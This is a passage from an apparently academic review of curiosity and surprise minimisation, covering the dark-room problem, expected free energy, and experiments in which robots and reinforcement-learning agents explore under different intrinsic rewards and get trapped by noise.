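From N = 8 the agent prefers the lamp (A) to C, and from N = 40 it also prefers B to C. Dividing its visits between stimuli never reduces total surprise, because the early visits to A or B are the most surprising and the agent would miss some of the less surprising later ones. With all three stimuli present, a far-sighted agent learns the lamp in a few visits and stays with it. It never studies B, since the lamp produces less total surprise at every horizon. The agent chooses B only if the lamp is missing and it looks at least 40 visits ahead.

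The result is much the same if the agent has no fixed horizon but counts each error γ times as much as the one before. It then prefers A to C if γ is above about 0.86, and B to C if γ is above about 0.97.

Foresight affects the agent's choice only at the start. After three visits to A, the error there is 0.125, and even an agent that looks one visit ahead will stay. After 14 visits to B, the same is true of B. An accident, or an experimenter who holds the agent in front of B for long enough, can therefore determine where it stays permanently.

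A blank wall that the agent already predicts perfectly has a total error of 0 at every horizon, so the agent prefers the wall to A, B and C however far ahead it plans. It also has no reason to leave the wall to prepare for later. It may know that it will eventually have to spend 20 visits at B, which will bring a total error of 8.78. Practising beforehand would reduce the error on those visits, but the errors made in practice also count, so the total would rise.

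Such an agent benefits from looking around when one observation prevents errors elsewhere. Suppose it must choose between two closed rooms, one with a blank wall and the other with C, and stay with its choice for N visits. Guessing leads to an average total error of 0.125 × N. If a sign on the door shows which room is which, and reading it brings an error of 1, the agent will read the sign once when N is 9 or more.

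### The dark room

The blank wall is the simplest case of the dark-room problem. In the dialogue with Thornton and Clark, Friston replies that a dark room can itself be surprising. He argues that organisms minimise H(s|m), the average surprise of their sensory signals *given the agent's model m*. This differs from H(s), the variability of the signals themselves, which is low in any dark room. A fan who finds a football ground empty receives very uniform signals but is still surprised, whereas a dark room is unsurprising to animals that have evolved to live in caves.

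The reply changes what counts as error at A. Suppose evolution has given the agent an expectation that lights change, so that its model always gives a steady light a probability of 1/16, whatever the agent sees. Every look at the lamp then carries 4 bits of surprise. Heads and tails share the remaining 15/16 equally, so each carries only 1.1 bits. The agent therefore leaves the lamp for the coin, though a different built-in expectation would make it return.

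Thornton objects to that freedom. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but respond differently when a blob of pink pixels appears in the picture. The first computes its probabilities from light and solid shapes, calculates that the blob is mildly unlikely, and moves about to get a sharper view until it crashes into a barrier. The second computes them from image statistics, in which blobs are normal, and does nothing. The third assigns a low probability to untextured colour and wanders off until it comes across a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

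Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, will select the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark objects that someone still has to specify the niche and the averaging period. Predicting how long an animal will stay with a toy requires knowing its expectations before watching it, although natural selection may well explain where those expectations came from.

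Sun and Firestone reopened the dispute in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They criticise *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. They first argue that hunger, the obvious answer, would not drive the agent out of a dark room. Hunger there gets steadily worse, so it is easy to predict, and an agent that only minimises error has no reason to avoid what it can predict.

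Sun and Firestone accept that built-in predictions about oneself, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms", would get the agent out of the dark room. But they compare this to how the behaviourist B. F. Skinner defended his claim that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any reward, such as talking to themselves, Skinner replied that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that reinforcement then explains nothing. Self-prediction seems to have the same problem. Either it is false, because people have no such predictions about rooms, or it is trivially true, because we can add "we predict that we will" to any description of what we do.

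Surprise minimisation also has difficulty explaining how a prediction could make anyone act. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the mismatch by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is often easier. If the agent *cannot* drop the prediction, it has to drink. Yet people who are fasting or on hunger strike do go without, apparently by revising what they expect of themselves.

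### Two replies and a rejoinder

Two groups replied in the same journal that year. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that the critics consider too short a period. An agent that minimises error over a long future must reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the dark room and accept more error now to have less later.

This is true of the sign on the door but not of the blank wall. A long horizon makes information worth having if the agent can use it to avoid later errors, as real animals, which cannot stay in one place for ever, often can. It doesn't make an agent curious about a display it could ignore. But Seth and colleagues do not rest their argument on the long horizon alone. Their agent minimises *expected* free energy, which includes a separate reward for information.

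In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark instead defend the built-in predictions, which are optimistic. An organism goes on expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and the persistent mismatch drives it to look for food. The more *precision*, or confidence, an organism gives a prediction, the more firmly it holds it. A hunger striker temporarily gives a political expectation more precision than a bodily one. If a child expects to be brilliant at mathematics and turns out not to be, the child lowers the precision of that expectation, which then stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary, correctable belief.

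In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets all bodily expectations. They doubt that anyone would stay in this "Homeostatic Room" either. The theory could add optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes, but calling a prediction optimistic means that it matches what the agent wants, and the theory was supposed to do without wants. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. If people acted to make their predictions come true, expecting to drink too much tonight should lead someone to drink more, but that person may instead ask friends to keep watch.

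They also ask over what period minds minimise error, whether a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. The answer matters in the three-stimulus room, where an agent that plans seven visits ahead settles at the coin and one that plans eight settles at the lamp, so a theory that doesn't specify the period is consistent with either outcome.

Van de Cruys and colleagues insist that the theory is testable, because everything else must follow once one has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations. That seems fair if the specification comes first. For example, an experimenter could measure how strongly an animal expects lights to change, then use that measurement to predict when it will leave a steady lamp. Inferring the expectation from the animal's departure would not test the theory, because the expectation would be chosen to fit the result.

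Klein's short unpublished comment *Predictive Processing* (2020) raises a more practical worry. The theory's tools include "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", and correcting errors takes time that an animal facing a lion does not have. Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the brain's guess was wrong, the brain needs many guesses to arrive at "elephant". If the signal specifies the whole difference between the guess and the scene, it is as large as a description of the elephant, and sending that description would be simpler. Klein grants that using error signals can be worthwhile in particular cases, such as controlling a limb. But the problem means that a theory can describe an animal's behaviour correctly without identifying the mechanism that produces it.

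Some of the disagreement comes from running several complaints together. *The Problems with Prediction* separates three of them:

- The *negative* problem is that minimising surprise seems to mean minimising stimulation. Surprise relative to a model answers this.
- The *positive* problem is that an agent without desires seems to have too little reason to play, explore or seize a chance. A wolf attracted only to its usual state would eat its usual amount of deer even when deer were suddenly plentiful.
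- The *triviality* problem is that an answer to the positive problem which appeals to inherited expectations may fit any behaviour.

The available answers depend on how much the theory is meant to explain. If it covers only some of what the brain does, other processes can seek rewards and get the animal out of the room, but the theory no longer unifies perception and action. If it covers everything the brain does, it must explain where the fixed expectations come from. Friston's principle offers an explanation by treating evolution itself as surprise minimisation, but it is also the version most open to the objection that it is trivial.

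### Expected free energy

Ordinary free energy concerns an observation the agent has already made. To choose what to do next, the agent in Friston's theory scores each plan by its *expected free energy*, G, and prefers plans with a low score. In the form given by *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), three things lower the score:

G = − preference − information about states − information about parameters.

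Preference is the average log probability of the plan's observations under a distribution that describes what the agent wants to observe. Information about states is about the current situation, such as whether a lamp behind a curtain is on, while information about parameters is about how things work in general, such as which pattern a display repeats.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) tests planning of this kind in a T-shaped maze. The reward is in one of the two arms, and a cue at another location reveals which. If the arms are equally likely to hold the reward, seeing the cue gives the agent one bit of information about states, so the agent does better to visit the cue before choosing an arm. Looking at the cue a second time gives it no further information.

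For the room with three stimuli, it is easier to use another arrangement of the same score:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

Risk is the difference between the states a plan leads to and the states the agent prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew both the state and the parameters, so it measures irreducible noise. "Novelty" here means information about parameters, not how rarely the agent has met a stimulus.

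Suppose the agent is equally happy to be at A, B or C, so that risk is the same everywhere and can be ignored. A, the lamp, has no ambiguity and provides no information, so it scores 0. At B, the agent starts with 16 equally likely patterns, and each look rules out half of those that are left. B has no ambiguity because the display is fully predictable once the agent knows the pattern, so it scores −1 for each of the first four looks. C scores +1 if the agent knows that the coin is fair. If the agent thinks every bias is equally likely, the first flip has 0.72 bits of ambiguity and provides 0.28 bits of information, so it scores +0.44.

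The agent therefore looks at B four times and never goes to C. An agent that sought only information would have watched the unfamiliar coin for a while.

After the fourth look the novelty at B is zero, and only risk and ambiguity are left. A and B now both score 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. (*The Problems with Prediction* describes a formal treatment by Schwartenbeck and colleagues in which agents visit several options when those options are nearly equal in value.) If the agent likes the lamp even slightly better, it goes back to the lamp and stays. It has no equivalent of boredom. It explores only until there is nothing left to find out, and after that its preferences determine where it stays.

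Preferences can also prevent exploration. One bit of information offsets a factor of two in preference, so an agent that plans one look ahead will ignore B if its preferences give the lamp more than twice the probability they give B. An agent that prefers dark rooms strongly enough will stay in one, however much it could learn outside.

### Whether exploration follows from free energy

The information terms make the agent leave the dark room, so their origin matters. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) sets out the usual argument that every agent minimises free energy and so must expect to go on doing so, and that because the future is uncertain, it must minimise expected free energy.

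Millidge and colleagues reply that the quantity called expected free energy is not the free energy one should expect. Free energy compares the model with the belief the agent holds *after* an observation. The natural way to extend this to the future is to average over the observations that might occur:

free energy of the future = average of log [q(x|o) / p(o, x)].

Here p(o, x) now includes the agent's preferences. Expected free energy has the belief *before* the observation in the same place:

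expected free energy = average of log [q(x) / p(o, x)].

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the average of log [q(x|o) / q(x)], which is the expected information gain. So expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. The cue in the maze, for instance, scores one bit lower than it would without the substitution.

The natural extension of free energy to the future keeps the complexity penalty, so it penalises plans that would greatly change the agent's beliefs. Millidge and colleagues show that this discourages the agent from seeking information. They propose a third quantity, the divergence between the futures an agent predicts and those it desires, which does encourage exploration. But this objective is also a choice that minimising free energy does not require.

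*Curious Inferences*, which shares three of its four authors with this critique, says that the information terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism". This is compatible with the critique's claim as long as one starts from expected free energy, but the critique denies that an agent has to start there.

Nuijten and colleagues have since derived expected free energy from ordinary free energy. They add *epistemic priors* to the agent's model, which are built-in expectations that favour informative plans and observations. One of them gives an observation more weight the more it would change the agent's beliefs about parameters, so an observation that provides one bit of information about them gets twice the weight of one that provides none. Minimising ordinary free energy under the enlarged model then amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a complexity penalty.

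Such an agent explores because its model leads it to expect that it will learn. This closes the mathematical gap, but, as with the expectation that lights change, we still have to explain where the expectation came from. A program gets it from its designer, but an animal would have to get it from evolution, and that claim would need evidence other than the exploring itself.

Two papers from 2026 continue work on the construction. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* argues that it needs a further correction before it amounts to planning over policies, which are rules for choosing an action in whatever state the agent reaches. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* gives the agent separate priors for learning how states produce observations and how one state leads to the next.

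### When error falls faster than expected

Van de Cruys and colleagues mention another reason an agent might leave a dark room. Organisms adopt goals more readily when they are reducing error better than expected, and expecting such reductions makes rich environments attractive. On this view, often called *error dynamics*, an agent feels good when error falls faster than it expected and bad when error falls more slowly.

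This resembles learning progress, but it predicts a shorter stay. At B, each visit reduces the error by a little less than the one before, but a progress-seeker is still rewarded each time. An agent that expects its latest rate of progress to continue is slightly disappointed by every visit after the first. If it has learned the whole error curve in advance, every visit goes as expected and it feels nothing. It would enjoy B only if the pattern suddenly became clear and the error dropped all at once.

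To keep enjoying itself, the agent has to keep finding or creating problems that turn out to be easier than they looked. This is a plausible explanation of play. A child who can easily stack four blocks tries five, or builds on a cushion, whereas an agent that wanted only low error would keep stacking four. The harder task creates new errors that the child can reduce quickly.

Error dynamics therefore handles the positive problem better than optimism about blood sugar does, because it makes a *change* in error valuable, as curiosity theorists had already proposed. But once surprise minimisers enjoy falling error, how they behave after reaching a stimulus no longer clearly distinguishes them from curious agents.

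### Predictions and set points

If organisms seek low error, one might conclude that low error is what they value, and that familiar things are good because they are easy to predict. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) disputes a similar proposal by Ratoff, who holds that humans have goals in the form of predictions and that people will probably build general artificial intelligence the same way. The paper replies that the danger lies in agents that can have arbitrary goals, almost none of which would make them friendly to humanity. It argues that an agent that merely acts like an average human would be safe but would add little to the humans we already have.

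Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, gives a reason to doubt that evolution produced agents that minimise prediction error. Engineers often give an agent extra reward for reaching unpredictable states because it then learns more. An agent penalised for reaching such states still learns some things, such as what the sign on a door says, but it explores less. If evolution faced the same problem as the engineers, it is more likely to have produced a taste for surprise than a distaste for it. Adding curiosity to a general aversion to error would also be difficult, since the curiosity would have to outweigh everything else in the system before it had any effect.

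Long engagement with a familiar stimulus is weak evidence that an animal minimises surprise. Any agent that has learned its surroundings well, whatever it wants, will repeat the actions that worked and return to the places where they worked, so its observations will become predictable. Someone who eats the same five dishes every week, for example, may like those dishes rather than the predictability. A better test would be to make the stimulus less predictable without making it less rewarding, and see whether the animal leaves.

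Defenders of the prediction-error account of values can answer that some predictions never change, and that organisms act to fulfil them. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold house has a *set point*, a value towards which it pushes the temperature, and does not predict 20 degrees. Calling the fixed predictions set points avoids this confusion, but it leaves the theory with little content, because one can describe the pursuit of any goal as reducing the distance to a set point. The account then leaves open whether an organism explores. It also doesn't explain why an agent would pursue a fixed prediction. On its own, a prediction that never changes is just a false belief that the agent never revises, and the agent needs a further mechanism to pick actions that would make it true.

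The agent could have a set point for surprise, so that it looks for more whenever it has met too few errors lately. This would get it away from the blank wall. But an agent with a set point of 0.25 would find that much surprise at C and never have a reason to leave.

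## Experiments with curious robots and simulated agents

### A robot on a playmat

In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's playmat with two toys, one it could bite and one it could bash. The robot had no task, and its only reward was learning progress. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite, and could combine a head turn with a bash or a bite. Three binary sensors detected an object in view, something in the mouth, and something moving in front of the head. About once a second, the robot chose an action and predicted what the sensors would read afterwards.

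The robot started without the information that biting only works on an object, or that it has to look at a toy to see it swing. It sorted its experiences into categories, split any category that grew beyond 50 examples, and measured its progress in each. About four times out of five it chose the action with the highest expected progress, and otherwise it acted at random.

The robot began with a short phase of random movement, while it still had too few categories to compare. It then almost stopped biting and bashing and mostly looked around. It rarely saw a toy in this phase, because it was learning that most directions have nothing in them. Once it could predict that, it had nothing more to learn from looking at empty space, and it took up biting and bashing, mostly where there was no object. These actions occasionally had an effect, so the robot could still learn something from them.

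Next, the robot began to turn towards the toys. Half of its actions were now just looks, and the rest were bashes and some bites, aimed at either toy. It was learning where the toys were and that acting on them could produce a reaction. In the last phase, it learned which action suited which toy. At times it bit the biteable toy and bashed the bashable one 30 times as often as a robot that acted at random.

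The published curves show the robot's actions and sensor readings, not its progress, so the explanations for each change are based mainly on how the program chooses actions. Oudeyer and colleagues drew the boundaries between the phases themselves. Other runs had a similar structure, but the number of phases varied a little and some came in a different order.

The robot abandoned empty space once it had learned that nothing was there. But it was still busy with the toys in the last phase, so the experiment doesn't show that it would leave a toy it had mastered. The experiment also provides little evidence about noise. The paper argues that an error-seeking robot would stare at a television full of "snow" for hours, but the closest thing to that in the experiment was people walking past, who could set off the motion sensor. The experiment also didn't test an error-seeking robot, because it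 compared the robot only with random action.

Later robots in this line chose goals as well as actions. In *Tracking Emotions*, Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020) simulated a robot that steers a camera and learns to produce particular views. It keeps a record of its errors for each view and favours views on which its error is falling steeply. The length of that record changes with the trend in the robot's overall error, which addresses the problem that no fixed length suits every stimulus. Schillaci and colleagues report that this robot did better than versions with fixed goals and a fixed amount of random movement. But it can measure its overall error only if the experimenters record test images beforehand.

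### An agent that looks for its own mistakes

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues instead gave a simulated agent an error-seeking reward. The agent moved about a room measuring ten metres by ten metres that held one or two objects, such as cones, cylinders and pyramids. It could push or twist any object it could see within two metres.

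In the main version, the agent's world model used the images from before and after an action to estimate what the action had been. A second network, the self-model, predicted how large the world model's errors would be over the next several steps if the agent took a given action. The agent favoured the actions with the largest predicted errors.

Haber and colleagues measured engagement by the share of frames in which an object was in view and within reach. At first the agent mostly moved itself around and rarely touched anything. Its prediction error fell as it learned the effects of its own movements, then rose because it had turned to the objects, which were harder to predict. The share of frames with an object in reach climbed to about 60 percent, but rose much less, or not at all, in control agents that acted at random.

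With two objects in the room, the agent reached a further stage in which it brought them together and played with both at once. This made its actions even harder to predict. The stage appeared when the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead but not when it predicted only 5, presumably because gathering objects takes many steps before it produces a reward. A version of the agent that predicted a summary of the next picture, rather than its own action, never learned to gather objects, even with the longer horizon. How an agent engages with a stimulus therefore depends on what its world model predicts, as well as on its reward.

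The agent does not lose interest in the objects in any of the stages. An agent that seeks prediction errors should stay with the objects for as long as they remain hard to predict, and the program also restarted each room from time to time. Haber and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may fixate on things it cannot learn, and their room contained an example. If the agent presses a block straight into the floor, the block does not move however hard the agent pushes, so the agent cannot tell from the pictures how hard it pushed. In principle, it could have kept getting prediction errors this way for ever.

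The robot on the playmat, which sought learning progress, and the agent in the room, which sought errors, both began with their own movements and went on to objects, roughly as infants do. Either reward is therefore enough to produce this sequence, so we can't tell from the sequence which of them, if either, an infant uses. Telling the two rewards apart requires giving the agent something it can't learn.

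### A television in the maze

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, which Burda and colleagues published the same year, tested error-seeking agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games. The agents received no reward for playing well, but they often did. They scored higher than a random player in 70 or 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how they processed the images.

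In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. An agent that seeks prediction errors can stay with this game because every brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict easily, so it tries to stay alive.

Noise did not trap the agents in the games, so *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested the noisy-TV problem in a maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent with no curiosity never found the goal. An agent given an error-seeking reward as well as the reward for reaching the goal typically learned to get there every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel.

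The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents still came to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran for long enough. This result is weaker than Bhaskara and Wang suggest in their plainer account of Curiosity-Critic, where they write that the study showed an agent staring at white noise for ever. The study measured how often the agents reached the goal, not how long they watched the television, and the reward at the goal gave them a reason to leave. An agent driven only by its prediction errors is a purer case of curiosity, and such agents did worse in later tests.

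### Predicting only what matters

One remedy is to predict a summary of the next picture that leaves out the noise, rather than the picture itself. In a method that Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, one network takes the pictures from before and after an action and learns to work out what the action was, much like Haber's world model. Its summary of each picture only has to keep the parts that the agent's actions affect. A second network predicts the summary of the next picture, and its error is the reward. Leaves blowing outside a window don't help identify the agent's action, so the summary omits them and they yield no reward.

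This remedy fails when the agent has a remote control. Its actions then affect the television, so the television stays in the summary, and the next channel is still unpredictable. The method also has drawbacks where there is no noise. The summary may omit something important that the agent can't affect immediately, and it keeps changing as the network learns, which makes the reward change too. *Large-Scale Study* found that summaries from a network with fixed random weights often worked about as well in Atari games, although the learned ones transferred better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. It also found that predicting raw pixels worked badly throughout.

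Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, measured how a remote control affected several curiosity rewards. They used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and counted how many the agent reached without any outside reward. They then added a one-pixel television, a random number that the agent could redraw with an extra action. In one version the car froze while the agent changed the channel, and in the other it rolled on with its engine off.

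| Reward | Coverage without television (%) | Coverage if the car freezes (%) | Coverage if the car rolls on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on a learned summary | 92 | 29 | 17 |
| Random network distillation | 67 | 31 | 28 |
| Disagreement among models | 91 | 69 | 77 |
| Information gain about the model's weights | 90 | 69 | 84 |
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 92 | 82 | 87 |
| None (random actions) | 15 | 12 | 13 |

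In the rolling version, the agent with the learned summary explored little more than one that acted at random.

*Random network distillation* also performed badly. In this method, a network with fixed random weights turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The second network's error is large for unfamiliar pictures and shrinks as they become familiar. The same picture always gives the same list, so an agent should lose interest in a television with ten channels. But a television that never repeats a picture always shows an unfamiliar one, so the method has the same weakness as counting individual pictures.

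### Asking several models

Another remedy is to train several world models on the same experiences and reward the agent when their predictions differ. Suppose three models are trained on the coin display C and initially give heads probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. As the flips accumulate, all three approach 0.5. Each prediction is still wrong by about 0.5, but the predictions no longer differ from one another, so the reward disappears. At the patterned display B, the predictions keep differing until each model has learned the pattern.

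In the Mountain Car test, the television reduced coverage by 15 to 24 percent for the agent that used disagreement between world models, compared with 69 to 81 percent for the agent that used the learned summary. Measuring disagreement requires the agent to train and consult several world models instead of one. If the models all make the same mistake, they also agree, and the agent leaves even though it could have learned more.

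Information gain about the model's weights held up about as well as disagreement. It measures how much each observation changes the agent's beliefs about those weights, so it requires a computationally demanding update of the model after every step. Latent Bayesian surprise, Mazzaglia and colleagues' own method, needs less computation. The model describes each situation by a hidden variable, and the reward is the divergence between its beliefs about that variable before and after seeing the outcome of an action. This method lost the least coverage in their test, but a similar reward failed in a later experiment.

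### Subtracting the noise

A single model can also estimate how noisy each stimulus is and subtract that from its error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, built a network with two outputs for every pixel, a prediction and an estimate of the variance around it. Apart from a constant factor and an adjustable weight, the network learns by minimising

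loss = squared error / variance + log(variance).

The network can reduce the first term by estimating a high variance, but the second term penalises it for doing so. At C, the average squared error is 0.25. An estimated variance of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.20, and an estimate of 1 gives 0.25. The loss is lowest, at −0.39, when the estimate is 0.25, which is the true variance. The agent's reward is then

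r = squared error − η × variance,

where the designer chooses the weight η. With η at 1, the average reward at C is zero and the agent has no reason to stay.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested agents with this reward in grid worlds with four or six rooms. One otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. With this action available, an ordinary error-seeker visited far fewer places, but the agent that subtracted noise was hardly affected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the television showed random photographs in place of the game. The noise-subtracting agent did better than an error-seeker predicting pixels, an error-seeker with a learned summary, and random network distillation. Without a television, the error-seeker with a learned summary and random network distillation did better than the noise-subtracting agent.

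In the two video games, η was 2 and the reward could be negative. With the same settings, the average reward at C would be 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.25, so an agent with an accurate estimate would be penalised for watching noise. The experiment doesn't show how much of the agent's success came from this penalty and how much came from the reward for error.

The method also depends on a good variance estimate. Mavor-Parker and colleagues accept that the subtraction may not remove exactly the error due to noise, and that the estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, which a curious agent is meant to explore. The reward for a learnable stimulus also vanishes before the agent has learned it if the variance estimate adapts faster than the prediction. This is because, while the network still predicts badly, the variance that minimises the loss equals its current average squared error, whether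 that error comes from noise or from what the network has yet to learn.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks, which reappear in random places whenever the car leaves the maze and re-enters. An error-seeker with a learned summary repeatedly went in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks nor the explosions. Its score was high because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze. With the noise subtracted, the agent explored more but scored worse, so the game score was a misleading measure of curiosity here.

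### How Curiosity-Critic performed

Curiosity-Critic also subtracts a learned estimate of the noise, but the estimate comes from a separate critic. Bhaskara and Wang tested it on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white dots, and neighbouring cells showed shifted versions of the same pattern, so learning one helped with the next. Each cell in the right half showed 200 new random dots at every visit. The agent started on the border and took 35,000 steps, and the experimenters repeated each run five times.

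They measured how well the world model predicted the learnable cells at the end, and how much of the last 5,000 steps the agent spent among them.

| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Late steps among learnable cells |
|---|---|---|
| Error-seeking | 7.11 | 0% |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
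| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Predicting grey for every dot, without any information about the patterns, gives an error of 7.07, so the error-seeker learned essentially nothing about them. It moved into the noise within the first few thousand steps and stayed there. This demonstrates lasting capture, which the maze with the television did not quite do.

Random network distillation did much worse, with an error of 6.84, when it received the dots instead of the agent's position. Every set of random dots was new to it, but when it received positions instead, they all soon became familiar.

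The reward for one-step learning progress finished at 2.94, behind random action, although in theory an agent that seeks progress should ignore noise. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the unreliability of an estimate from a single observation. The estimate is probably also biased, because the agent measures its improvement on the observation it has just learned from. Suppose an agent at C gives heads a probability of 0.5, sees heads, and raises that probability a tenth of the way to 1. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, so it collects a reward of about 0.05 though it knows no more about the coin than before. The next flip will bring a similar reward.

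An agent that counted its visits to each cell did even worse, with an error of 5.59. This is odd, since an ideal visit-counter would spend equal time in each half and should learn at least as much as a random walker. The cause may be how the agent learned to act on its reward rather than the reward itself.

Curiosity-Critic also learned fastest. It brought the error below 3 after 13,400 steps, while random network distillation with positions needed 21,700. The agent still spent 29 percent of its late steps in the noisy half, although Bhaskara and Wang write in their plainer account that it learned to avoid that half almost entirely. Comparison with the version that knew the true noise level suggests that most of this time there resulted from errors in the critic's estimates.

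Bhaskara and Wang compared only rewards that need a single world model, so they did not test disagreement among an ensemble of models. Their results therefore don't show whether a critic avoids noise better than an ensemble, only that it should need less computation. They also have not yet tested the method in a visually complex world.

### The best drive depends on the world

These tests ask whether an agent escapes from noise. In 2025 Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, asked more generally where agents with different rewards end up. They generated artificial worlds of 100 states. Some worlds had four different rooms joined by corridors:

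- The *sink* room was easy to fall into, with 50 extra one-way connections leading there from elsewhere.
- The *source* room had 50 extra one-way connections leading out.
- In the *stochastic* room, every action led to a random neighbouring state.
- The *neutral* room had no special features.

Gruaz and colleagues let each agent explore 50 such worlds for 10,000 steps and recorded the share of time it spent in each room, which directly measures engagement after contact. Agents that sought surprise, a form of error-seeking reward, came to spend much of their time in the stochastic room. Agents that sought novelty soon spread their visits almost evenly over all the states. Both results match the predictions for the three-stimulus room.

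Agents that sought information gain explored well at first, then acted at random because they had nothing left to learn and every action looked equally good. A random walker in these worlds spends most of its time in the sink room, since it keeps falling in and rarely finds the way out. An observer who recorded only the later steps might conclude that the agent preferred the sink room. The reward explains why an agent loses interest in a stimulus, but what the agent does next depends on how it chooses between equally valuable options.

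No single reward was best in every world. The researchers scored agents on how fast they found every state, how accurate their models became, and how evenly they explored the world. Across 135 types of world, information gain usually did best on the first two measures and novelty on the third. But the order could reverse when the states formed a long line with many connections back to a sink. There, novelty-seekers were among the quickest to find every state, while agents that sought surprise or information tried each untested action, many of which dropped them back into the sink. In a world that branched like a tree, novelty-seekers were among the slowest, because they headed for new places and missed the side branches.

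An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures. The two complement each other because information gain helps the agent learn how the world works but fades, whereas novelty keeps leading the agent back to places it has not seen for a while. These return visits are wasteful in a world that never changes, but when the researchers placed a reward somewhere after 2,000 steps without telling the agents, the novelty-seekers found it fastest.

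These agents remembered everything and planned with their learned models. Gruaz and colleagues point out that people seem to rely much less on such planning in complex environments, so a different reward could be best for people.

### Control as a reason to stay

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, begin with a child who has two new toys, one that lights up whenever the child presses a button and one that flickers at random. They compare novelty and information gain with *empowerment*, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. An agent has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of empowerment in a place where three actions lead to three different outcomes, and none where the outcome doesn't depend on the action.

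Unlike the curiosity rewards, empowerment does not fade. A button that the child understands completely still gives control, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to keep pressing it. A progress-seeker would eventually leave both toys, and an error-seeker would stay with the one that flickers. If a child kept pressing a familiar button, that would be evidence against a pure learning-progress account, although a surprise minimiser might do the same.

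Mantiuk and colleagues tested the rewards in a grid world with walls, patches of ice, and lava that killed the agent. In the first simulation, the agent knew its position and direction and took 10,000 steps. With information gain as its reward, it discovered the most places, but it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slide and often slid into the lava. With empowerment as its reward, it stayed where it started and never died. With the sum of the two as its reward, it explored most of the world and then avoided the ice once it had learned that it had little control there.

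Gruaz and colleagues had also found that empowerment-seeking agents stayed in places they knew, usually the sink room. An agent expects to have no control in an unknown place because it cannot yet predict what its actions will do there. When the researchers gave the agents a correct model of the whole world, the same reward led them to the source room, which offered the most choices. Empowerment thus determines where an agent stays, but the agent needs some other drive to explore first.

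In the second simulation, the agent had to learn its own description of the world from pictures, using a program called Dreamer. Novelty now worked badly because the agent's description of familiar places kept changing slightly, so it found enough novelty without going anywhere new. Information gain worked well in predictable worlds, but where walls moved at random, the agent fixated on them and rarely reached the goal.

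This seems to contradict both the theory, in which information gain from noise fades, and the success of latent Bayesian surprise, which uses almost the same formula. The likely explanation is that the Dreamer agent measured information about the *current state* of the world rather than about *how the world works*. If its description has to record where a wall is, every random move of the wall changes its beliefs, so it keeps gaining information even after it has learned the odds of each move. Whether such a reward resists noise therefore depends on whether the learned description includes the noise, and not only on the formula.

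Mixtures also helped here, though less than in the first simulation. When the agents moved to new worlds with an external reward to find, those that had combined information gain with empowerment generally did as well as or better than those that used either alone. Mantiuk and colleagues say researchers still need to check these mechanisms against human behaviour.

### Designing tests for real animals

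Simulations can suggest how an experimenter might identify an animal's drive. Gruaz and colleagues calculated six rewards along the path of an agent that acted at random. While that agent was still learning about the world, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, since both are high for unfamiliar actions and low for familiar, predictable ones. A brain signal that follows one of them will therefore usually follow the other. Yet when agents sought these rewards, one ended up staying in the stochastic room and the other did not. An experiment with both reducible and irreducible uncertainty, long enough for the subject to learn everything learnable, would separate the two drives much better than a recording of early exploration.

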